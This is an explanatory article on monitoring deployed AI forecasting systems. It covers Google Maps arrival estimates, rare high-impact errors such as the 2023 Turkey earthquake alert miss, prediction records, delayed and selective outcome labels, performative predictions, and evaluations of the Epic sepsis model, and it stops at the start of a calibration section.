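# Checking an AI system's forecasts against outcomes, revising its model and catching rare high-impact errors

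## How the loop works, and what an average error hides

Many AI systems in daily use make forecasts, such as when a parcel will arrive or whether a hospital patient will get worse overnight. Once the outcome is known, the people who run the system can compare it with the forecast, and if the two keep disagreeing, they can change the system. Predicting, comparing and revising form a loop, and without the last two steps nobody knows whether the system still works.

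AI systems still need the loop even if they were tested before release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, points out that such tests mostly take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. The report's three workshops and review of 87 papers also showed that the field's validated methods, and even its common terms, are still at an early stage.

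### Arrival times in Google Maps

A driver asks Google Maps for a route and gets an estimated time of arrival. That estimate is a *forecast*, an advance statement of what will happen or how probable it is. The *outcome* is what someone later observes, in this case how long the trip took.

Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues (2021), in *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps*, describe how the deployed system estimates travel time. It treats common routes as chains of stretches, each about 20 short road segments long. For each stretch, a neural network predicts the travel time for a car entering now and for cars entering 10, 20, 30 and 60 minutes from now. The system then works along the route in order, using the predicted time for each stretch to calculate when the car will reach the next one and so which of that stretch's predictions to use. The network is this system's *world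 model*, the part that represents how the surroundings behave and what follows from an action (here, taking one road instead of another). A world model can be learned or written by hand.

The team compared predicted and actual times for every tracked trip in one week of January 2021. A *loss* is a number for how bad an error is, and they used several. For training, they chose one that grows with the square of the error up to 400 seconds and linearly beyond that, so that a few trips with extreme errors would not dominate training. To decide which models to launch, they used root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error. In New York it was 119 seconds, compared with 130 for a simple sum of live travel times. Their headline figure, the share of trips whose error exceeded a threshold, fell by more than 40% in Sydney. This figure counts a trip one second over the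 threshold the same as one four hours over.

Time of day had long been a good predictor of traffic speed. *Google Maps 101* (Lau, 2020) gives the example of a Californian freeway where traffic moves at 65 mph in the early morning and 15 to 20 mph in the late afternoon. Then lockdowns cut worldwide traffic by up to half, and Google changed its models to favour patterns from the last two to four weeks over anything older. Such a change in conditions is called *distribution shift*. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) separates a change in the inputs a system receives from a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. If traffic is no longer slow in the late afternoon, the relation has changed, and more training on old rush hours makes the forecasts worse. Distribution shift also affects language models. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example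 of a model from before 2023 that still places Lionel Messi at Paris Saint-Germain.

A later revision addressed the general estimate's poor accuracy for drivers in carpool lanes. On one Seattle highway at rush hour, cars in those lanes averaged 65 mph while the rest averaged 25 mph, so a single forecast could not be accurate for both. *How we created HOV-specific ETAs in Google Maps* (Ahmadian, 2025) reports that separate estimates improved accuracy by 75% for the drivers who used them.

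### What to change after a surprise

Suppose the forecast is 30 minutes and the trip takes 50. What should change?

A lorry may have broken down just before the driver left, when no phone on that road had slowed yet. In that case, the estimate of the current situation was out of date, and newer readings will fix it without any change to the model. Google's system already makes this kind of correction by routinely refreshing a table of predictions. Derrow-Pinion and colleagues tried refreshing it every 15 seconds and found no measurable harm in waiting up to two minutes.

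Or perhaps the road clogs every weekday when a school lets out, and the model doesn't include this pattern. Live readings will not help the next driver who sets off ten minutes before school ends, so the model of how the world behaves needs revising.

Or the forecast may have been fine. It gave a one-in-ten chance of a 50-minute trip, and this may have been one of those trips. The driver had a plane to catch but planned around the middle estimate. In that case, the rule for acting on forecasts needs to change, so that the driver leaves earlier when being late would have serious consequences.

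*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 400 works, uses separate notation for these. One component, $q_\phi(z_t \mid o_{\leq t}, a_{\leq t-1})$, infers the present state $z_t$ from the observations $o$ and actions $a$ so far. Another, $p_\theta(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_t)$, predicts the next state from the previous state and an action. The policy $\pi$, which picks the actions, uses the model's outputs but is not part of the model.

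The separation is useful because the rule is often the easiest of the three to change. In *Conformal Predictive Distributions for Contextual Order Fulfillment Optimization*, Ye, Hijazi and Van Hentenryck (2026) forecast delivery dates on more than five million orders. Their forecast is a probability distribution over dates. A retailer can use the middle of the distribution, or a later date if late parcels cost more than early ones, and can switch between them without retraining anything. With a rule that gave late errors more weight, detection of late deliveries rose from 3.8% to 79.4%. The forecast changed along with the rule, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the rule, and a later date will also be too pessimistic more often.

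A single late trip rarely shows which of these repairs is right. Chu and colleagues, borrowing from the philosophy of science, note that a failed prediction counts against the whole combination of parts that produced it, and only further diagnosis isolates the faulty one. That takes many comparisons, which people eventually summarize as an average.

### Two models with the same mean error

An invented example shows what an average error can hide. Two models each make 100,000 forecasts. Model A is wrong by exactly 1 minute every time. Model B is wrong by half a minute on 99,990 forecasts and by 5,000 minutes, or almost three and a half days, on the other ten.

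Model A's errors add up to 100,000. Model B's add up to 49,995 + 50,000 = 99,995, so model B has a very slightly lower mean error.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean error | 1 | 0.99995 |
| Median error | 1 | 0.5 |
| 99th-percentile error | 1 | 0.5 |
| Forecasts within 1 unit | 100% | 99.99% |
| Mean of the worst 1% of errors | 1 | 50.5 |
| Largest error | 1 | 5,000 |

A team that chose by the mean, the median or the 99th percentile would pick model B. Accuracy, measured as the share of forecasts within 1 unit, favours model A by only a hundredth of a percentage point, which most people would round away. The 99th percentile doesn't reflect the size of the ten failures, even though it is meant to describe bad cases. It is the error that 99% of forecasts do not exceed, and the failures make up only one in ten thousand forecasts. They could be errors of 5 million and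 the entry in the table would still be 0.5.

Bank regulators faced this problem too. Before the 2008 financial crisis, capital rules for trading relied on value-at-risk, which is in effect a percentile of losses. The Basel Committee's *The market risk framework* (2019) explains that the revised standard of January 2016 replaced it with expected shortfall, the average of the losses beyond that percentile. Model B's expected shortfall at the 99% level is the 50.5 in the table. Root mean squared error also separates the two models: it is about 50 for model B and 1 for model A.

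Both remedies work only if the ten outcomes are in the data. Often they are not, because finding out what happened can require a person to read a case file or inspect a machine, which is impractical for 100,000 records. If the team checks 1,000 records at random, each of the ten failures has a 99% chance of being left out of the sample. The probability that all ten are left out is $0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$, so the check has only about a 9.6% chance of including at least one.

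No sample of 1,000 records can give a mean error close to the true value of 1. Nine times in ten, the sample's mean error is exactly 0.5, which makes model B look twice as good as model A. If the sample contains one failure, the mean rises to about 5.5. The team would have to check about 26,000 records for a 95% chance of catching at least one failure, so auditors look for ways to choose records that are more likely than average to contain one.

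The ten failures are the *tail* of model B's errors, the rare and extreme end of the distribution. Scores for probability forecasts can also hide poor performance in the tail. *Signature-Kernel Based Evaluation Metrics for Robust Probabilistic and Tail-Event Forecasting* (2026) argues that common scores do this because they mostly reflect the body of a distribution.

Many rare errors deserve no attention. How much an error matters depends on its probability multiplied by its size. Model B's failures contribute 0.0001 × 5,000 = 0.5 units per forecast, as much as all its ordinary errors combined. If each failure were an error of 50 instead, they would contribute 0.005 units, and the team could probably ignore them. Errors of 5,000 that occurred once in ten million forecasts would contribute 0.0005 units.

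Even this arithmetic understates how bad model B is, because it treats one error of 5,000 minutes as equal to ten thousand errors of 0.5 minutes. Waiting an extra half minute does almost no harm to each of ten thousand people, but one person whose medicine comes three and a half days late may die. So the loss has to be measured in units of actual harm before anyone multiplies it by a probability.

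### A miss that the median did not register

In Google's earthquake alert system, for example, Android phones detect the first, faster waves of an earthquake, and a server estimates the magnitude to forecast how hard the ground will shake in places the damaging waves have not reached. Phones get a quiet notice if the forecast is for light shaking, and a "TakeAction" alert, which fills the screen and sounds an alarm, if it is for strong shaking. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) reports that the median error of the first magnitude estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 over three years.

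On 6 February 2023 a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-east Turkey at 04:17, when most people were asleep. Google's warning system estimated the magnitude at between 4.5 and 4.9. According to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*, the system sent 469 TakeAction alerts, although ten million people could have received one. More than 55,000 people died in that earthquake and a second one the same day.

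Such a miss would barely move an average. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 312 detected earthquakes a month over three years, or roughly 11,000 in all. Across that many events, one error of three magnitude units adds about 0.0003 to the mean error and has almost no effect on the median.

The fault lay in the system's estimate of the earthquake, not in its alert rule, since an estimated magnitude of 4.9 does not call for a loud alarm. Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes* describes three fixes. The algorithm now follows an earthquake for 30 seconds instead of 10, it is more selective about noisy phones, and the quieter alert no longer makes phones vibrate, because the vibration disturbed the sensors measuring the earthquake.

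The ten-second limit also suggests why the error fell where it did the most harm. In *The smartphone system that detected seismic activity and saved lives in Venezuela* (Simon, 2026), the Harvard seismologist Mostafa Mousavi explains that a fault takes time to rupture, and that the final magnitude is hard to judge until the rupture ends. Nearly all earthquakes are small, so a short window would work for most of them but fail on the largest. The ten failures in the invented example could have been any ten forecasts, but in real systems whatever makes an event rare may also make it hard to forecast and harmful to get wrong.

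The revised algorithm produced ten million TakeAction alerts when Google re-ran the 2023 earthquake through it. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the engineers already knew about that earthquake when they made the changes. Venezuela's magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 earthquakes in June 2026 were a new test, and Simon reports 1.4 million alerts of the most urgent kind. The miss rate is still unknown without a count of the phones that should have received one.

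In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) distinguishes predicting what is likely to happen from assuring safety, which also requires covering what could happen when an assumption fails. World models typically leave their assumptions and operating limits outside the model.

### How much of the loop a system closes by itself

Google engineers diagnosed the failure and rewrote the algorithm. Other systems do more of that work themselves, and Chu and colleagues propose three levels for describing how much they do.

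A *predictor* makes local, one-step predictions. It may infer the present state, predict the next one, predict what a sensor would record in a given state, or infer which action led from one state to another. By definition, it has to be accurate over a single step or a short horizon, in conditions like those of training, but it doesn't have to stay accurate when its predictions are chained together.

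A *simulator* does chain them. It can estimate $\hat{p}(\tau \mid z_0, a_{1:H}, c)$, the probability of a future course $\tau$ given a starting state $z_0$, a sequence of $H$ actions and a set of constraints $c$. To qualify as a simulator, a model must meet three conditions. Its simulated futures must stay usable over all $H$ steps, changing an action must shift the predicted course in a stable and sensible direction, and the futures must follow the laws of their domain, such as the laws of physics or the semantics of a computer program.

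An *evolver* revises the model itself. It produces a new model $\mathcal{M}_{t+1}$ from the current model $\mathcal{M}_t$ and new deployment evidence $d_t$. It has to trace failures to causes it can act on, using evidence it can replay. Its fixes have to persist beyond the session as rules, tests or skills. Each update has to pass regression checks and be reversible before it becomes the default.

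The levels describe what a system is doing at a given moment, and one system can move between them. Chu and colleagues also warn that people use "closed loop" both for a model that helps to plan actions and for a model that changes in response to its own failures, though only the second makes a system an evolver.

The person or machine running the loop must first record each forecast and match it to an outcome. The next step is to score the forecasts, first as a whole, including their calibration (whether stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies), and then for the tail and for failures too rare to show up in testing. The remaining steps are to search the records for costly failures, run alarms while the system operates, and revise the model. Some agents revise their own world models.

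## Recording each forecast and matching it to what happened

Suppose a hospital computer gives a patient a 22% chance of developing sepsis in the next 24 hours. In sepsis, the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection, and early treatment can save the patient's life. The computer alerts a nurse, a doctor starts antibiotics, and a day later the patient does not have sepsis. The forecast may have been a false alarm, or the antibiotics may have prevented sepsis.

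To tell these apart across thousands of patients, the hospital needs to store a *prediction record* for each forecast. The record holds the forecast, the circumstances in which the system made it and, later, the outcome.

### What to store

Below is an invented record for this patient. The last column lists what the hospital could not check if the field were missing.

| Field | Entry | Check that fails without it |
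| --- | --- | --- |
| Time of forecast | 3 March, 02:15 | Whether the forecast came before the outcome, and how much warning it gave |
| Horizon | Next 24 hours | Whether the forecast was wrong or merely early |
| Full probability | 0.22 | Calibration, and whether a different alert threshold would work better |
| Inputs as seen | Temperature 38.4 °C, heart rate 112, lactate not yet measured | Whether the fault lay in the data or in the model |
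| Model version | 2.3, alert threshold 0.20 | Whether a revision helped |
| Action taken | Nurse alerted 02:16, antibiotics 03:05 | Whether treatment may have prevented the outcome |
| Resolution rule | Patient first meets the Sepsis-3 criteria by 02:15 on 4 March; staff read the chart on 8 March | Whether someone picked the definition after seeing the result |
| Outcome and date entered | Criteria not met, 8 March | How long outcomes take to arrive |

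The horizon can change the result a great deal. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial sepsis model at four US health systems. At the University of Michigan, sepsis followed 2% of the scores above the alert threshold within four hours, and 13% at some point in the stay. Someone who stored the alerts without a horizon could report either figure.

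The resolution rule must also specify which forecasts count. That model produced a new score every 15 minutes, so the median Michigan patient had 93 scores. A common measure for such models is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. At Michigan the AUC was 0.82 when each patient counted once, and 0.75 when every score counted as a separate four-hour forecast. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many studies count each patient once.

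Storing the input values with each forecast is more reliable than storing only a link to the patient's chart, because the chart may not hold what the model received. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, held focus groups with people who run machine learning systems. One participant had noticed a fall in the number of predictions and discovered that an input was arriving empty. Some faults of this kind appear only in the values sent to the model, while the stored tables look normal.

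### Why nobody should update the forecast

Once the system has made a forecast, the record has to keep it unchanged, even if the model improves before the outcome arrives.

Suppose a bank's model gives a Monday payment a 5% chance of being fraudulent, and the bank approves it. By Wednesday, ten customers have reported fraud at the same shop, and the bank retrains the model, which now gives the Monday payment a 90% chance. If the payment turns out to be fraudulent, the bank has to score the 5%, because that was the forecast it had when it approved the payment. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) sets out this rule for models that learn continuously: evaluators score the prediction made when the case arrived, before the model has used any labels that came in while the outcome was unknown. The bank might still phone the customer because of the 90% forecast, but it needs to record that forecast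 separately.

The inputs can change too. A laboratory may enter a result at noon for blood taken at 2 a.m., and anyone who later rebuilds the 2 a.m. forecast from the chart will give the model information it didn't have at the time. The resolution rule also needs to be recorded before the outcome is known, because people who can see the outcome can easily favor the definition that makes their model look good. Developers who forecast how often a new AI model will misbehave have the same reason to register their forecasts before release. A simple safeguard is a log that lets staff add corrections but not delete anything.

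### Outcomes that arrive late

The time between a forecast and its outcome is the *label delay* ("label" is the machine-learning word for a recorded outcome). The delay is a bigger problem when bad outcomes take longer to arrive than good ones. Often, a bad outcome is recorded only when somebody reports it, and the case counts as good until then.

Take a bank that handles 10,000 card payments a week, of which 200 are fraudulent. Customers report 30% of the fraud within a week, 60% within two weeks, and so on until they have reported all of it after five. On the day the bank counts, its records look like this:

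| Age of the payments | Share of fraud reported by that age | Reports so far | Apparent fraud rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 weeks | 100% | 200 | 2.0% |
| 4 weeks | 90% | 180 | 1.8% |
| 3 weeks | 80% | 160 | 1.6% |
| 2 weeks | 60% | 120 | 1.2% |
| 1 week | 30% | 60 | 0.6% |

Fraud seems to have fallen by 70% in a month, although the actual amount has not changed. If fraud had doubled in the newest week, to 400 cases, customers would have reported 120 of them, and the apparent rate would be 1.2%, still below the 2.0% of the oldest week.

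Yin, Amoaba and colleagues (2026), in *Drift or Immaturity?*, found the same effect in 4.2 million mortgages, which can take years to default. They trained models on data that counted every loan that had not yet defaulted as good. The models' predicted default rates for the six most recent years of lending were too low, with a median error of 59–66%.

The easiest remedy is to compare groups at the same age. One week after payment, the previous week's group had 60 reports and the newest has 120, so the doubling is visible immediately. This comparison requires a record of the date each outcome arrived.

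The bank can also model the delay. Yin and colleagues define a group's *maturity* as the share of its eventual events that have already happened:

$$m_c = \frac{G_c(A_c)}{p_H(c)}$$

Here $G_c(A_c)$ is the fraction of group $c$ that has had the event by its present age $A_c$, and $p_H(c)$ is the fraction that will have had it by the final deadline $H$. The bank estimates maturity from older groups and divides the number of reports so far by it. For the newest week, 120 reports divided by 0.3 gives an estimated 400 by the deadline. Insurers have long used a method like this, called the chain ladder, to estimate final totals for recent groups of claims.

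To pool several weeks, the bank adds up the reports and divides by the number of payments, counting each payment only in proportion to its maturity. In the original example with no change in fraud, that gives

$$\frac{60+120+160+180+200}{10{,}000 \times (0.3+0.6+0.8+0.9+1.0)} = \frac{720}{36{,}000} = 2\%,$$

which is the true rate. Without the correction, the pooled rate is 720 / 50,000 = 1.44%.

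The correction is especially important for systems that automatically choose how much old data to keep. Such a system compares recent data with older data and discards the older data when the two differ. When outcomes arrive late, the two always differ because the groups are of different ages. Yin and colleagues proved that, given enough data, several standard methods keep only the youngest group even when nothing has changed. Collecting more data makes this failure more likely. In the example, it would leave the bank with an estimate of 0.6%, worse than any other choice of window would give.

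In a preregistered replication, correcting for maturity cut the error of the models' predicted rates by 73% on 1.4 million small-business loans and by 91% on 3.9 million federal court cases. The reduction on mortgages was smaller during the 2006–2012 housing crisis, at 18–42%.

Dividing by maturity assumes that new outcomes arrive as fast as old ones did. Suppose the bank adds a button to its app that makes fraud easier to report, and customers now report 60% of it in the first week. There are still 200 cases of fraud, but the newest week has 120 reports, as many as if fraud had doubled at the old reporting speed, so the correction produces a false alarm. In one of Yin and colleagues' worked cases, events arrive 30% faster than usual and the true seven-year rate is 10% lower than before, yet the chain ladder shows a 7% rise.

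The bank could in principle estimate the new speed from the young group itself, but with two years of data on a seven-year outcome, matching the precision of a known speed would take 58 times as much data in that worked case. Estimating each group's own speed produced no significant gain in any of the four datasets. It is more practical to ask whether anything about reporting has changed, and to wait. After a second week, a real doubling would have produced about 240 reports, more than the 200 cases that would exist if only the reporting had sped up.

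Waiting for every outcome before retraining also leaves the model out of date, as *MTL-MHOL* (2026) describes for predicting online purchases. Training after a short wait, however, teaches the model that many eventual buyers did not buy. The paper's method divides the delay into time windows and trains a separate part of the model for each, so that training can start when the shortest window closes.

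How long a case has stayed open also gives some evidence about its outcome. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) notes that a user who has not bought by day 7 is less likely to buy at all. In the bank example, a payment starts with a 2% chance of being fraudulent. That chance falls to 140 / 9,940, or about 1.4%, after a week without a report, and to 0.2% after four weeks.

### Proxy signals and their blind spot

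While outcomes are missing, a team can watch *proxy signals*, measurements that may change when forecasts get worse. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) lists seven kinds, including changes in the inputs, changes in the scores, the model's own uncertainty and disagreement between models. Solozobov tested three of them on about 590,000 card transactions with artificial changes introduced. The combined signal from the three detected every change that affected the inputs, but none that altered only which transactions were fraudulent.

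A more sophisticated signal of this type would not have helped, because the model computes its scores from the inputs. If the inputs look the same as before, so do the scores. Fraudsters can exploit this by making their payments resemble honest ones.

A popular method called confidence-based performance estimation has the same weakness. It uses the model's own probabilities to estimate how often the model is right. If the model rates each of 1,000 payments as 95% likely to be honest, the method estimates that 950 are. If fraudsters change tactics and only 800 are honest, the estimate is still 950. The method relies on the model being well calibrated, which is what the bank wants to check.

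Proxies also change when nothing is wrong. One team in the focus groups expected its model to flag about 5% of cases and would treat a jump to 20% as a sign that something was wrong with either the population or the model, though the jump alone would not show which. Proxies are useful for deciding which cases to investigate early, since a statistical alarm can use even a few real outcomes.

### Outcomes that the decision hides

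A decision can determine which outcomes anyone gets to see. A lender who refuses an applicant, for example, won't find out whether that person would have repaid. Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it using bail. Courts use risk scores to predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime if released. If the judge detains the defendant, nobody can observe either outcome.

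Retraining on the cases whose outcomes are visible can make a model worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a deliberately simplified example. Every applicant repays. Nine in ten are of type $-1$ and the rest are of type $+1$. The model has a single adjustable number $\theta$ between 0 and $B$. It gives an applicant of type $x$ the score $\theta x$ and accepts scores of zero or more.

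With any positive $\theta$, the lender accepts only type $+1$. All of these applicants repay, so retraining on their records raises $\theta$ to its maximum, $B$. The lender becomes as confident as the model allows that type $+1$ repays, and equally confident that type $-1$ does not. If the lender had seen everyone's outcomes, retraining would have set $\theta$ to 0 and it would have accepted everybody. The error in $\theta$ is therefore $B$, however large $B$ is. The lender would see no sign of this error, because every loan it makes is repaid.

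An honest way to report such results is to give a range. Suppose a lender accepts 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 35 of those accepted default. The default rate among all applicants would be 3.5% if none of the 300 refused would have defaulted, and 33.5% if all of them would have. If earlier lending gives good reason to believe that between 5% and 20% of the refused would default, the range narrows to 5.0–9.5%. Valdrighi and colleagues train the model against the worst case in such a range, and in a lending simulation it performed almost as well as a model trained on all outcomes. The worst-case guarantee holds only if the true rate lies within the assumed range.

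Refused applicants may not behave like accepted ones with similar files, because the person who decided may have known more than the file contains. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses a judge who sees things in court that the algorithm does not. If the judge released only the most reassuring defendants with a given record, the detained ones with the same record were probably riskier. The data then support only a range of estimates. To get a single number, the analyst has to assume that the decision did not depend on anything outside the records that is related to the outcome, and that every kind of defendant had some chance of release.

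Doctors face a similar problem when they predict neurological recovery, since the decision to treat affects whether anyone can observe a recovery. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' judgements of what would have happened to patients whose outcome is missing. Its evaluation keeps these judgements separate from the observed outcomes because the experts can be wrong.

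### Outcomes that the forecast changes

In the sepsis example, the outcome was visible but the alert may have changed it. Forecasts that influence what they predict are called *performative*.

Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 patients a 40% chance of getting worse. The hospital treats everyone above 30%, and treatment prevents half of the cases. So 20 patients get worse, and the model seems to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. After the hospital retrains it on these records, the model gives similar patients a 20% chance, so nobody treats them and 40 of the next 100 get worse. A second retraining restores the 40% forecast, and the cycle starts over.

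There is a mathematical condition under which retraining settles down. Let $\ell$ be the loss and $D(\theta)$ the distribution of cases that results when people react to model $\theta$. Each round of retraining picks the model that does best on the cases produced by the last one:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{D(\theta_t)}[\ell(X, Y, \theta)]$$

Valdrighi and colleagues restate an earlier theorem that this process converges if $\epsilon\beta/\gamma < 1$. Here $\epsilon$ measures how strongly the cases change when the model changes, $\beta$ is a limit on how sharply the loss responds to the data, and $\gamma$ measures how steeply the loss rises as the model moves away from its best setting. The hospital violates this condition because a tiny change in a forecast near its 30% threshold can decide whether a patient gets treated.

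Retraining can converge on a bad result. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts a high chance of death, after which doctors withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient dies. The records will show an accurate forecast, so retraining will not change it. Similarly, a forecast that a borrower will default can lead to a higher interest rate, and the extra cost can cause the default.

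Recording whether doctors treated each patient lets the hospital separate treated patients from untreated ones. But comparing the two groups directly would be misleading, because doctors treat the patients who look sickest.

### Forecasts that nobody acts on

The most direct remedy for both hidden and altered outcomes is to make a forecast for every case but not act on the forecasts for a small random share. A participant from a financial technology company told Leest and colleagues that his team had "control traffic" for which it made predictions but took no action.

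Suppose a bank's model flags 5,000 payments a month as likely fraud. The bank lets a random 2% of them through as a control group and blocks the rest. Of the 100 payments let through, 30 turn out to be fraudulent. Each of the 100 represents 50 flagged payments, so the bank can estimate that about 1,500 of the 5,000 were fraudulent and about 3,500 were honest. The 95% range is wide, at roughly 21% to 39% fraudulent. To make this estimate, the bank needs the prediction record to show whether each payment was in the control group and what its chance of selection was.

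Control groups of this size do little for rare failures, which a small random sample will usually miss.

Ethics also limits the use of control groups, because the people in them bear a risk so that others can benefit from the information. That may be acceptable if the harm is small and the bank refunds it, or if nobody knows whether the action helps. It is not acceptable to withhold antibiotics from patients who probably have sepsis just to measure a model. Even a bank would probably exclude very large payments from its control group, so it would learn least about the cases where an error costs the most.

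A hospital can avoid much of the problem by running a new model silently before launch. The system makes and stores forecasts, but clinicians don't see them, so care goes on as before and no patient loses anything. The hospital still learns only what happens under its usual care. Hospitals can also easily miss the chance to test silently. Wong and colleagues considered doing so with the old and new versions of their sepsis model, but the hospitals already depended on sepsis alerts and could not turn them off.

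Leest and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 data scientists, engineers and managers from six organizations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. The sessions lasted 54 to 82 minutes. Participants mapped their own system onto a printed poster, then discussed real incidents, including how each problem surfaced and how they found its cause.

Participants in six of the seven sessions tracked the predictions themselves, while those in four tracked outcomes such as purchases or prevented losses. In four sessions, people described organizational obstacles to capturing outcomes:

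- Two groups said that feedback arrived too late to be useful.
- Two groups could not withhold action from anyone because of regulation or business risk.
- One group wanted customers' opinions, but its product had no place to ask for them.
- One group gave priority to building models over running experiments.

Even teams with outcome data struggled to link a change in sales to a change in the model, because other things were changing too. Some relied on people to notice problems. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," one participant said. The same group once took a few months to discover that a filter was excluding a quarter of its data. Routinely counting the forecasts that have no matching outcome would take little effort and would catch some faults of that kind.

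The researchers recruited participants through LinkedIn, Slack communities and their own contacts, and did not compare participants' accounts with dashboards or incident reports. There were only seven sessions, so the counts are better evidence of which obstacles exist than of how common they are.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a US company that sells patient-record software, offers hospitals a model that predicts sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the first version, for which Epic reported an AUC of 0.76–0.83.

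In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of a sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. It produced alerts on 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%), so 843 of the stays with alerts, about one in eight, involved sepsis.

The gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figures came largely from a disagreement about what to count. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, objected that hospitals bill differently and that clinicians miss sepsis, so the model had learned to predict the cases clinicians recognized, at the time they recognized them. His team used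 a definition closer to the one federal agencies use and removed alerts that came after a clinician had already acted. Singh also said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, given its definition.

Epic disputed the study's conclusions. According to Healthcare Innovation, the company replied that the Michigan team had set a low alert threshold, which would produce more false alarms, and that sepsis deaths had fallen 4% at another hospital group using the system. The threshold could explain the number of false alarms but not the AUC of 0.63, because the AUC doesn't depend on a threshold.

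The number of missed cases also overstates the harm. Of the 1,709 patients without an alert, 60% still received antibiotics in time because their doctors had spotted the problem. The benefit was small for the same reason, because only 183 of the patients the model identified had not already received timely antibiotics.

The time stamps mattered because the first version used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise when a doctor already suspected an infection. A later Michigan study kept only the scores from before treatment began, and the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

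Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals train on their own patients' data. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran it at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in 2024. They stored a score every 15 minutes, showed none of the scores to clinicians and left the model unchanged. They then checked the same forecasts for 198,494 hospital visits against each of three official definitions of sepsis.

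| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

For the same patients and forecasts, the number of sepsis cases more than doubles from one definition to another. A hospital that had not fixed its resolution rule beforehand could have chosen which AUC to report. Using only scores from before doctors ordered blood cultures or antibiotics made little difference in this case. Using only scores from before the first lactate test, often an early sign that doctors suspect sepsis, lowered the Sepsis-3 AUC to 0.75.

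Wong and colleagues' study is the largest test of the second version in live use, covering 227,091 hospital visits. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four health systems. The researchers set the threshold at each health system to catch 60% of sepsis cases, and at that setting 13–26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The first version ran in the background on the same patients. Its AUC was 0.65–0.84, and 7–14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

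The researchers excluded from the 60% figure patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using first-hour scores when a blood count is not yet available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, so it gave a usable warning for about 42% of Michigan's sepsis patients.

Live alerts may also have inflated the model's measured accuracy, as Wong and colleagues acknowledge. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if clinicians take a culture and give antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to do both, which makes the patient more likely to meet the definition. This could also have biased the comparison between versions, since only the second version was producing alerts. But Wong and colleagues note that sepsis rates did not change significantly after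 the switch, and that the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version. The silent test at Mass General Brigham is also reassuring, because no alert could influence the outcomes there and the AUC of 0.89 falls within the same range.

A month after Wong and colleagues' study, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) published *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. They combined three studies of the sepsis model, covering 922,754 patients, and calculated an average AUC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61–0.70). All three studies tested the first version of the model, so this average doesn't necessarily contradict Wong and colleagues' results. Epic made a similar point about the review as a whole in a statement to Vaidya, a health technology reporter, and cited the four-system study as evidence for its current model. Pooling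 results from the two versions without recording which was tested would give an average that doesn't accurately describe either one.

Even for the first version, the average AUC is a poor guide to performance at a particular hospital, because the AUC at individual sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. Patel and colleagues recommend that each hospital run a model silently on its own patients before using it. The second version needs this silent test too, even though hospitals train it locally. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to send alerts at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37, so if Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more of its sepsis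 patients.

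## Scoring the forecasts as a whole

The sepsis studies judged their models mainly by AUC, which depends only on how a model ranks patients. If a programmer halved every probability the model produced, the AUC would stay the same, but a patient with a 40% risk would get a forecast of 20%. A hospital that treats everyone above a 30% risk needs accurate probabilities.

### Calibration and sharpness

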